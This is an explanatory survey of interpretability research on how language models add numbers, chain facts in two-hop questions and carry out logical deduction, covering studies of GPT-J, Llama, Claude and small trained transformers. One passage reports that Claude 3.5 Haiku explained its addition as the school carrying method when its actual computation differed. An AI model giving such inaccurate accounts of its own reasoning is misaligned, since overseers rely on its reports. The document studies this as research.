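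Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9/10, or 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

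They could not find the rotation itself in GPT-J. A model could compute it with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but their experiments identify only the inputs and outputs of this step, and several procedures could connect them. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, although Llama is much better at addition than the other two, getting 98.0 per cent of two-digit sums right.

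The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 can respond to every sum that ends in 5, and a plot of its activity will look like a rule of thumb about last digits. The helix may therefore describe the neurons' input, while the rules describe how each neuron responds to it. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one exact procedure or only approximate it.

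### Working through 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show how such rules can fit together. They made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adding 36 and 59, and found two main paths that run in parallel.

| Stage | Path for rough size | Path for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the operands | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
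| Lookup | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "6 plus 9" |
| Property of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The left column does not add up exactly because its labels are approximate. Neither path contains the answer, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The next closest, 85, is seven away. The rough estimate already determines the tens digit, so the model does not need to carry a one from the units. If the model adds this way, a sufficiently poor estimate should produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, which would be a good test of the account.

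The lookup stage is necessary because a simple feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose such a feature took the operands directly as inputs and was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, the feature would also be active for at least one of them, although neither adds up to 5. A model therefore needs features for particular combinations of operands before it can have a feature for a property of the sum.

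When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as the earlier one. The model's explanation described the school method, which it could have learned from text, rather than its own calculation.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a list of academic references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This change is much better evidence against memorisation than a correct answer to 36 + 59.

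The same features can provide an intermediate result. In the graph for (4 + 5) × 3, the "4 plus 5" features promote 9 as an answer by default. But other features, which respond to the form of the expression, help direct the 9 into a multiplication, and the model gives 27. The model seems to calculate a partial result and use it without writing it down. However, this is only one graph, and the researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

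### When the order of the steps matters

A model can add or subtract a series of numbers without computing a partial sum, because it can take each number with the sign in front of it and combine them in any order. This applies to A + B + C and to all the three-operand problems that Mamidanna and colleagues used, but not to (4 + 5) × 3. Their results show that Llama-3-8B doesn't store partial sums at earlier positions when a problem doesn't require them. They don't show what it does when a problem requires them.

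Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used problems that can require a model to compute partial results. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, with all arithmetic modulo 23, as in the iGSM problems. The model had to give the value of the last variable without writing out any steps.

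When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work step by step. It was trained on chains of up to five steps, solved all the test problems of that length, and got 99 per cent right with six steps and nearly 90 per cent with seven. Patching had effects at the end of each premise, in deeper layers with each successive step. The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. With a limit of six tokens, the length of one premise, the model solved nothing, but accuracy recovered quickly once the limit let tokens read from the previous premise. So a transformer can calculate a result at one position and pass it to the next, but this model may not have learned to keep track of variables, because the value it needed always came from the previous premise.

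The model that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled premises solved only about 40 per cent of five-step problems, and did hardly any better when a test problem's premises were in order. Its errors depended mainly on subtraction. In the chain above, the model can skip the variables and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second premise is b = 3 − a instead, the correct calculation is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. The 6 and the 2 have changed sign, although their own premise is the same, and another such subtraction later in the chain would change them back. To get the signs right, a model has to track how the premises depend on each other.

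The shortcut fails when a premise subtracts a variable. On five-step problems with the steps in the right order, the model was correct 92 per cent of the time if no premise subtracted a variable, 20 per cent if one did and 4 per cent if two did, which is about the rate expected from guessing among 23 possible values. Patching a related model gave a similar result, with the positions of variables affecting the answer only when the variable was being subtracted.

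More training made the failure less severe. Lin and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2, already pretrained on ordinary text, on up to 500,000 templates for five-step problems. With the premises in order, it solved 92 per cent of problems in which three of the four later steps subtracted a variable, and 47 per cent when all four did. A model that only combined the numbers with their written signs could not do this. The title's claim that such reasoning consists of shortcuts is therefore too strong, although the larger model hadn't learned a fully general procedure.

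Large models showed the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 30 per cent when two premises subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such premises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse as the number of these subtractions rose. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the only evidence that they use the shortcut is that they make mistakes where it fails.

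### Do different models use the same circuit?

Most of these findings come from GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied a simpler task, comparing two numbers, in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Every model answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers patched activations between pairs of questions with the two numbers swapped.

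In Qwen2.5-3B, patching two attention heads in layer 24 restored 37 and 20 per cent of the effect, while no other head restored more than 8 per cent. The two heads' outputs differed clearly between "yes" and "no" questions, and steering along that difference often reversed the model's answer. The other three Qwen models also had one or two prominent heads in a middle or late layer. But in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the difference between "yes" and "no" was already visible in the residual stream before the most important head, which suggests that this head passes on a comparison that other components have made.

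Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can perform equally well with different mechanisms. Their evidence is suggestive, but they overstate the contrast between families. They say no head in Llama3-8B stands out, yet its top head restored 23 per cent and the next 9 per cent, compared with 22 and 13 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. They also looked for the difference only in the two directions along which the activations vary most, so the Qwen models may contain the comparison earlier in a form that this method misses.

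Still, the details of addition may differ between models. Llama 3 encodes each number below 1,000 as a single token, whereas Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits and must then recombine them. Tokenisation cannot explain every difference, since Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into digits and still seemed to differ in how they compare numbers.

### Is a collection of rules of thumb reasoning?

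Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics between a robust algorithm and memorisation. Its rules are tied to particular ranges and patterns, which is one reason not to call it reasoning. Someone who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length, but a neuron that supports results between 150 and 180 does not help with six-digit numbers. The rules also produce errors that an exact procedure would not, and the model has no evident way of detecting them.

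However, no single rule contains the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model derives two incomplete facts about the sum and combines them into a number that neither fact could have supplied alone. Column addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and nobody concludes that people who use it are only remembering. The model also uses its "6 plus 9" feature to date a journal volume, which shows that it can apply what it has learned far beyond ordinary sums.

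The second answer is more convincing, because adding two numbers in this way is a calculation and not a lookup. But this addition is a single operation, and multi-step reasoning requires a model to use the result of one operation in the next. A model that uses rules of thumb can still do this, as (4 + 5) × 3 appears to show. The subtraction problems suggest that the large models of 2024 often couldn't do it reliably within a single pass, even when each step was easy for them.

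## Do models find the intermediate fact when they answer a two-step question?

Some factual questions, like (4 + 5) × 3, require one result to obtain the next. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model first needs Texas, the intermediate entity. Researchers have traced how three models process this sentence and found a representation of Texas in each. But models often find the intermediate entity and still give the wrong answer.

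### Texas between Dallas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the sentence with "Austin", and grouped the active features by what they respond to. Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both the two-step path and the shortcut at once.

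The graph describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model apparently identifies the state separately from the kind of answer the sentence needs.

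The researchers then took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so later layers must be able to get from a state to its capital. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The swap does not show how much the model's ordinary answer depends on the Texas features and how much on the direct association.

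### The same steps in open models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced individual MLP neurons, which requires no approximate replacement. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the output score. They picked 23 of these with informative descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude: Dallas, Texas (only two neurons), "state", "capital", neurons that promote capitals and neurons that promote "Austin".

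They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way expected from the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name another state's capital.

These group results come from one question and hand-picked neurons. The researchers also tested a single neuron in layer 23, which promotes capitals, on 50 questions about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The model must have had the state available in these cases, and this neuron evidently helps it get from the state to the capital.

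In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping. They made graphs of Gemma-2-2B answering 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate entity and half with a country. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the features into groups based on their descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate entity in 97 graphs. When the other three were checked by hand, two had suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and the third had none.

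GPT-5 mini was also given the question, so it could have guessed which entity to look for. However, the groups it found affected Gemma's answers as expected. Silencing them lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it. The same happened on questions Gemma had originally got wrong, where it had apparently found the intermediate entity but made too little use of it.

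### Why the second step fails

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this kind of failure with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" For each of six open models, they removed questions that the model could answer without the first entity, or without the relation linking it to the intermediate entity. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

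The study used a method called Patchscopes to find out what an activation encodes. The researcher inserts the activation into a new prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and lets the model continue. If an activation taken from the word "Dallas" makes the model write about Texas, the activation probably encodes Texas. Unlike the logit lens, this method can identify names that span several tokens.

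On questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the intermediate entity first became readable at the end of the first entity's name, around layer 9 of 32 on average. The answer became readable at the last token around layer 13 or 14. Blocking the last token from attending to the first entity in some of the layers in between often changed the answer. These results fit a model that finds Texas at "Dallas", passes it to the last token and looks up the capital there.

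On questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the intermediate entity was readable just as often (in 46 per cent of cases), but about three layers later. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model stores many of its facts in the earlier layers. If it finds Texas too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that Austin is the state's capital.

They tested this by back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer and ran the model onwards from there. This lets the model use the earlier layers again after it has found the intermediate entity. The table shows how many wrong answers back-patching corrected when applied at the first entity and at the last token.

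| Model | Average layer where the intermediate entity is first readable: right answers | The same: wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected at the first entity | Wrong answers corrected at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
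| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are upper limits because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. To use the method in practice, someone would need to know in advance which pair to choose. The table also offers only mixed support for late resolution. In two of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was negligible. Late resolution is probably one of several causes of failure.

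*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) describes another mistake, in which the model prefers the intermediate answer to the final one. The study used a different word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and analysed 568 chains of three people in Llama2-7B. Among the three candidates compared, the model preferred the correct person in 52.3 per cent of cases and the intermediate person, Mozart's mother in this example, in 42.4 per cent. In the rest it preferred the equivalent of Mozart's own spouse. The mistake is like completing "Dallas's state's capital is" with "Texas".

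This word order makes the mistake easy. When the model processes "state's", "capital" has not yet appeared, so the late layers at that token prepare to output "Texas". If the last token copies this information in layer 28 of 32, it receives Texas in a form that directly promotes the word "Texas". The few remaining layers raise the score of "Austin", but they raise the score of "Texas" more. Yu and colleagues see this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues. In their view, the second step does come late, but it fails because the intermediate entity scores higher than the answer, not because the later layers lack the fact.

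To address this, they added a new component, back attention, to layer 6 of four models and trained it on the task. It lets this early layer use activations that higher layers produced in a first pass. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 per cent in Mistral 7B. The training may account for some of this gain. In the Mozart example, though, the component had learned to send activations from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, which is roughly what researchers do by hand in back-patching.

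Experiments on models trained from scratch suggest why a fact can be available in one layer and not in another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions about some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had been the second step of a question in training. It failed when that fact had appeared in training only on its own, even though it had learned the fact.

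Their explanation is that recalling a single fact doesn't require much of the upper layers. When the model learns that the capital of Texas is Austin, the lower layers can do the lookup and the upper ones only have to pass "Austin" to the output. In the Dallas question, the lower layers produce Texas, and the upper layers then have to look up its capital, a fact they never learned. As evidence, they found that a linear map could predict the final activation from the layer 5 activation almost perfectly on single facts, but much less well on two-step questions. Training the upper layers to use the missing facts greatly improved the model's answers. So did running the same layers twice, which makes the lower layers' knowledge available for the second step.

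Repeating layers may not be enough, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that both a standard transformer and one with repeated layers failed almost all two-step questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then designed models that pass the intermediate entity to the second round as a token embedding, the format it would have in a prompt. Two of the three designs answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When such a model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

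### Can the answer appear before the intermediate fact?

If a model works through a question step by step, it should represent Texas before Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four steps. A three-step version of the Dallas question might be "Who is the mayor of the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers used questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could recall. They again used Patchscopes to read entities.

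On two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable before the answer, as predicted. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity became readable at the first entity around layer 4.6, and the answer at the last token around layer 10.1. On four-step questions, Llama's final answer became readable around layer 4.2, before even the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In GPT-J, the first intermediate entity still appeared before the final answer on average with four steps, around layer 5.4 compared with layer 9.5, but the model had answered only 42 four-step questions correctly.

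Liu and colleagues propose that models first recall many associated facts at once and then select among them. MLPs in early layers do the recall, and what they retrieve at each token depends on the words before it. By the end of the Dallas question, "capital" and "state" might already have led the model to recall several capitals, including Austin, before it has identified Texas. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the fact that fits best. On this view, the step-by-step path is only the most likely of several, and a shortcut occurs when early recall determines the answer.

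An answer can be readable early without affecting what the model writes, so they also tested whether it has an effect. They ran each question normally but replaced one activation with its counterpart from a run in which they had added noise to the first entity. Then they measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The early layers at the last few tokens should matter if early recall helps to choose the answer, but should matter little if the model works strictly step by step, because the intermediate entity has not reached them yet.

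Early activations at the last tokens mattered more than those at the first entity in GPT-J, where their effect grew with the number of steps, but much less in Llama 3 8B. This supports the recall-and-extract account in GPT-J. But in Llama 3 8B, which had the clearest inversion, the early answer seems to contribute little to the final one.

Patchscopes may also make answers seem to appear earlier than they do. The method counts an entity as readable if any of several generated texts names it, and common answers could turn up by chance. The inversion in Llama 3 8B persisted after Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy texts, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Their results are a good reason not to extend the step-by-step account to long chains, but on two-step questions they match the order that Biran and colleagues found.

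### Removing the shortcuts

A model that represents Texas at the right time may still answer "Austin" mainly because it associates Austin with Dallas. Pan and colleagues describe research that found "shortcut neurons" linking the first entity directly to the answer. These links cause problems when someone edits a model's knowledge. If an edit moved Dallas to another state, a model with this shortcut might still answer "Austin".

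In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) created SOCRATES, a test of what models can do without such shortcuts. They found that for 85 per cent of an older set of two-step questions about celebrities, the celebrity and the answer occurred together in a single public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, it was 100 per cent. The Dallas question would probably fail this check too, since so many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

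SOCRATES contains only questions whose first entity and answer never occur together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The researchers couldn't inspect most models' training data, so they used these documents, from six public corpora, as a substitute. A check with Google Search gave similar results for the question types that models did well on.

The researchers also had to exclude guesses. A model might complete "the capital of the state is" with "Austin" because Austin is a well-known capital. They dropped a question for a given model if the model answered it correctly both in full and with the first entity or the whole first step removed. They also dropped cases in which the model wrote out the intermediate entity. A model's score is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly, counting only those for which it knows both facts.

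Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 per cent and GPT-4o 7.6 per cent. On a set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of these precautions, the average score across models was about three times as high as on SOCRATES. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8 per cent, so it could combine the facts once it had written down the intermediate entity.

Scores varied greatly with the type of intermediate entity. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 per cent and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. The filters removed far more questions of some types than of others, so 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES go through a year and only 166 through a country. The low overall scores therefore mostly reflect performance on questions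 that go through a year. A US state is presumably more like a country, so these results don't imply that the Texas step in the Dallas question is an illusion.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together. Consistent with this, the intermediate entity in Mistral 7B could be read with Patchscopes more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better overall. Both leading models in this test date from 2024, so newer ones may score higher.

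The researchers could rule out direct associations more firmly for OLMo 7B, because they had all its training data in training order and 557 versions of the model saved during training. In 110 cases, the model could recall both facts at some point, the first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence, and guessing was unlikely. The model answered the two-step question correctly at some point in only 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. A memorised link between the first entity and the answer can't explain these correct answers.

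### When both facts are in the prompt

When a question relies on facts a model learned in training, researchers can't be fully sure what the model has seen or how well it knows each fact. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting invented facts in the prompt. A prompt could state that the city of Orvel is in the state of Tarn and that the capital of Tarn is Melk, then ask for the capital of the state containing Orvel. Each step only requires looking up a fact in the prompt, but the model has to use the result of the first lookup in the second.

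This is easy if the prompt contains only one capital. Guo and colleagues therefore added distractors (other chains of the same form). They trained a three-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on prompts containing five chains in mixed order. The symbols for the entities changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not memorise the answers.

After about 400 training steps, the model had learned to guess among the five possible answers. It could tell capitals from states because a state appears twice, once as the place a city belongs to and once as the place that has a capital, and the two appearances cancel out in the output. A capital appears only once, so its contribution remains.

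At around 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly, and it soon reached nearly 100 per cent. The model now used one layer for each stage of the search:

1. In the first layer, each entity's position receives a copy of the entity it follows from, so Tarn's position records Orvel and Melk's records Tarn.
2. In the second layer, the Orvel at the end of the prompt attends to the position that records Orvel, and copies Tarn from it.
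3. In the third layer, the same final position uses Tarn to find the position that records Tarn, and copies Melk.

This circuit adds one lookup to the two-layer circuit that continues A B C A B with C. Its third layer depends on the second layer's result, so the model must find Tarn before it can reach Melk. Each further step in a chain would take one more layer. Theorists have described another method that needs fewer layers on long chains, but the model tended to learn the sequential one.

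To check whether this method caused the sudden improvement, the researchers simulated its development with only three parameters, one for each stage. The simulation reproduced the sudden improvement but not the early guessing phase. Because the researchers built the sequential method into the simulation, the result shows that this method can emerge abruptly but doesn't rule out other changes in the transformer at the same time.

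Pretrained models resembled the small model in its guessing phase. With a single distractor, Llama2-7B's probability for the right answer fell by half, and the wrong chain's answer became about as likely. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B also had trouble with distractors. Guo and colleagues then trained Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, after which it usually answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. They had predicted this, because the sequential method works for any number of distractors.

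These tests show that Llama2-7B behaves like the small transformer, but not that it uses the same three stages, because any procedure that reliably connects the right names would also cope with extra chains. They also show that a little training can teach a pretrained model to combine facts that it could previously only guess between.

Ordinary pretraining seems to teach this skill slowly. A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, tested models with up to 8 billion weights that were trained on up to a trillion tokens of public text. Every model could find a person's birth year almost perfectly when the question needed only one lookup. When the model had to go through another person to find the year, only the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and most models were close to random guessing. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage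 over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

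## Have researchers recovered whole procedures for logical deduction?

Researchers have traced a deduction method called backward chaining almost completely in one small transformer. In pretrained models they have found shorter procedures, on much narrower sets of prompts. Backward chaining starts from the conclusion and works back to the known facts, whereas the three-layer transformer that found Tarn before Melk followed a chain forwards from its starting point. Working backwards can be easier in a deduction problem because the known facts may lead in many directions, only one of which reaches the conclusion.

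### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each tree has 16 nodes, and each node leads to at most two others. The prompt lists the connections, then the goal and the root, and the model outputs the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

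The difficulty is choosing a branch, because nothing near the root shows which branch leads to the goal. Take a tree with three levels, in which R leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F. If the goal is E, the model has to write B after R. It does so in these steps:

1. In layer 1, the position of each connection's end receives a copy of its start, so the E in the pair B–E also records B. The last position in the prompt, which holds R, receives a copy of the goal, E.
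2. In layer 2, the head at the last position attends to the connection that ends in E and copies its start, B.
3. In layer 3, the head attends to the connection that ends in B and copies R.
4. The last position now holds the route from R through B to E, so the model can write B.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in steps 2 and 3 deduction heads. They resemble the head that continues A B C A B with C, but they copy the item before the earlier occurrence of the current item instead of the one after it. One layer prepares the connections and each later layer can climb one level, so a six-layer model can climb five levels in a single pass.

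If this account is right, the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two levels above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. The researchers tested this by swapping the heads' outputs between such trees, a method called causal scrubbing. Ordinary patching shows whether an activation matters, and causal scrubbing also checks what it represents. On paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance, on a scale where 0 means uniform guessing.

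For longer paths, the model uses spare positions as working memory. These positions hold commas or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. While the last position climbs from the goal, the spare positions climb from other nodes, and the model later joins the pieces where they overlap. As this account predicts, when the researchers replaced the contents of the spare positions after layer 4, nothing changed on paths of up to four steps and very little on paths of five, but performance suffered on longer ones.

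The model also has a fallback for when it can't connect the goal to its current position. Heads in the last two layers raise the scores of nodes that come directly after the current one and have further nodes after them. In the example, this wouldn't help the model choose between A and B, but if A were a dead end, the heads would favour B. This one-step lookahead is only an informed guess, since a branch that continues may not lead to the goal.

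The analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the leaves up to the root, although the researchers trained the model on shuffled lists. They also gave each node two tokens, one for when it starts a connection and one for when it ends one, a convenience missing from ordinary language.

### A procedure that replaces memorisation

In the tree task, the prompt supplies all the facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) instead studies how a model learns to combine facts stored in its weights. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and many of the two-step conclusions that follow from them.

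After about 14,000 training steps, the model reproduced over 99 per cent of its training examples, but its accuracy on new conclusions had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. It rose to almost 100 per cent after about 50 times as much training as the model had needed to fit the examples. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

The intermediate entity was readable in layer 5 throughout training, but patching at different stages showed that it had hardly any effect on the answer at first. The model had mostly memorised an answer for each question. During grokking, the upper layers learned to use the intermediate entity to look up the second fact.

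Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. In one of their settings, 38,000 of the 40,000 facts could appear in two-step training examples, with nine examples per fact. A model that memorises has to store 40,000 + 9 × 38,000 = 382,000 items. One that works in two steps needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 items. Training penalised large weights, which favours the method that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, grokking came sooner with more examples per fact or a stronger penalty, but not with more entities at the same ratio.

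The explanation also predicts the failure Zhang and colleagues found with facts that never serve as a second step in training. Wang and colleagues had kept 5 per cent of the facts out of all two-step examples, and the model could not combine those facts even after 2 million training steps.

The same kind of model did generalise to held-out facts when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Neither lookup depends on the other, so this success is little evidence of whether a model can chain facts together.

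Changing either the architecture or the training data can help with this failure, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the architecture. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that models with repeated layers could combine held-out facts, and could handle longer chains than in training if they ran more repetitions. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the problem in an ordinary transformer by changing only the training data. They presented each fact a second time after a placeholder token, which moved it to the position of the second step in a two-step question. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from near zero to 100 per cent. The method failed if only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, or if the researchers removed all two-step examples. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research also reached nearly 100 per cent without changing the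 architecture, by training on written intermediate steps.

Late generalisation alone does not prove that a model has learned a two-step procedure. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with repeated layers on extra questions that used the held-out facts as second steps. Its accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking, but they did not find the intermediate entity with the logit lens when the model answered correctly. This method can miss an entity that is present, so they also taught the model 2,000 new facts. It memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. Models in which the intermediate entity was readable could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second. Even a genuine two-step circuit may therefore work only when the model has practised using the second fact.

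### Recovering a proof from attention patterns

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for signs of deduction in pretrained models. They used a probe to try to recover a reasoning tree, which shows which statements in the prompt the answer depends on and in what order. The probe's only input is the attention that each statement receives, averaged over heads. From this it predicts whether a statement is useful and, if so, its height in the tree. The classifier is deliberately simple and gives each statement the label of the most similar cases.

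Each decision has a score that compares the probe with the same probe on a model with random weights:

score = (F1 − F1 on random model) / (1 − F1 on random model)

F1 is a standard measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. If the probe's F1 is 0.9 on the trained model and 0.6 on the random one, the score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

The method worked well after GPT-2 was given extra training to find, for instance, the third smallest of 16 numbers. The tree for this task first selects the three smallest numbers and then the largest of those. The scores were 0.92 for the first decision and 0.96 for the second, up from 0.13 and 0.14 before the extra training. Removing the 10 per cent of heads most selective for a number's size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40 per cent most selective for its position made little difference. This suggests that the model uses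 the attention patterns that the probe relies on.

The results for LLaMA 7B are harder to interpret. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in simple English, the score for finding useful statements fell from 0.45 with four statements in the prompt to 0.09 with 24. The model still answered 86 per cent of the longer problems correctly, so average attention evidently leaves out much of the information the model uses. The score for height fell only from 0.93 to 0.80, but the trees in this test had at most two levels. The two levels probably correspond to a fact and the rule that applies to it, and the probe may only be distinguishing facts from rules by how the model attends to their wording.

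Accuracy on ProofWriter correlated with the height score at 0.71, but easier problems could raise both. The researchers also did not remove any heads from LLaMA to test whether the patterns matter in that model.

### Four families of heads

*A Implies B* (2024) examines individual attention heads in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and states that A is true, B is false and D is true. Asked about C, the model should write a short proof that begins with "A". To choose this first letter, it has to find the right rule and then the right fact before it writes anything. Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof for about 83 per cent of such problems after seeing four solved examples, and Mistral-7B did so for about 70 per cent after seeing six.

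The researchers changed only the question, from C to E, which changed the correct first letter from A to D. They then patched attention heads between the two runs and found four families of heads that affected the answer. MLPs had little effect, apart from the one in the first layer.

| Family | Job | Example from Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | Find the rule that leads to the letter in the question | A head in layer 19 gives over 85% of its attention to the rule's conclusion |
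| Rule-moving heads | Carry this information to the last token, where the proof begins | A head in layer 23 gives about 50% to the letter in the question |
| Fact-processing heads | Find the relevant fact | A head in layer 26 gives about 60% to the sentence with the right fact |
| Decision heads | Select the letter to write | A head in layer 30 gives about 80% to the right letter |

Attention patterns alone would be weak evidence for these roles, so the researchers tested the roles separately. For example, they swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and patched only the keys that heads use to locate each rule. The rule-locating heads showed the strongest effects in this test, while the fact-processing heads showed the strongest effects when the researchers changed the facts instead.

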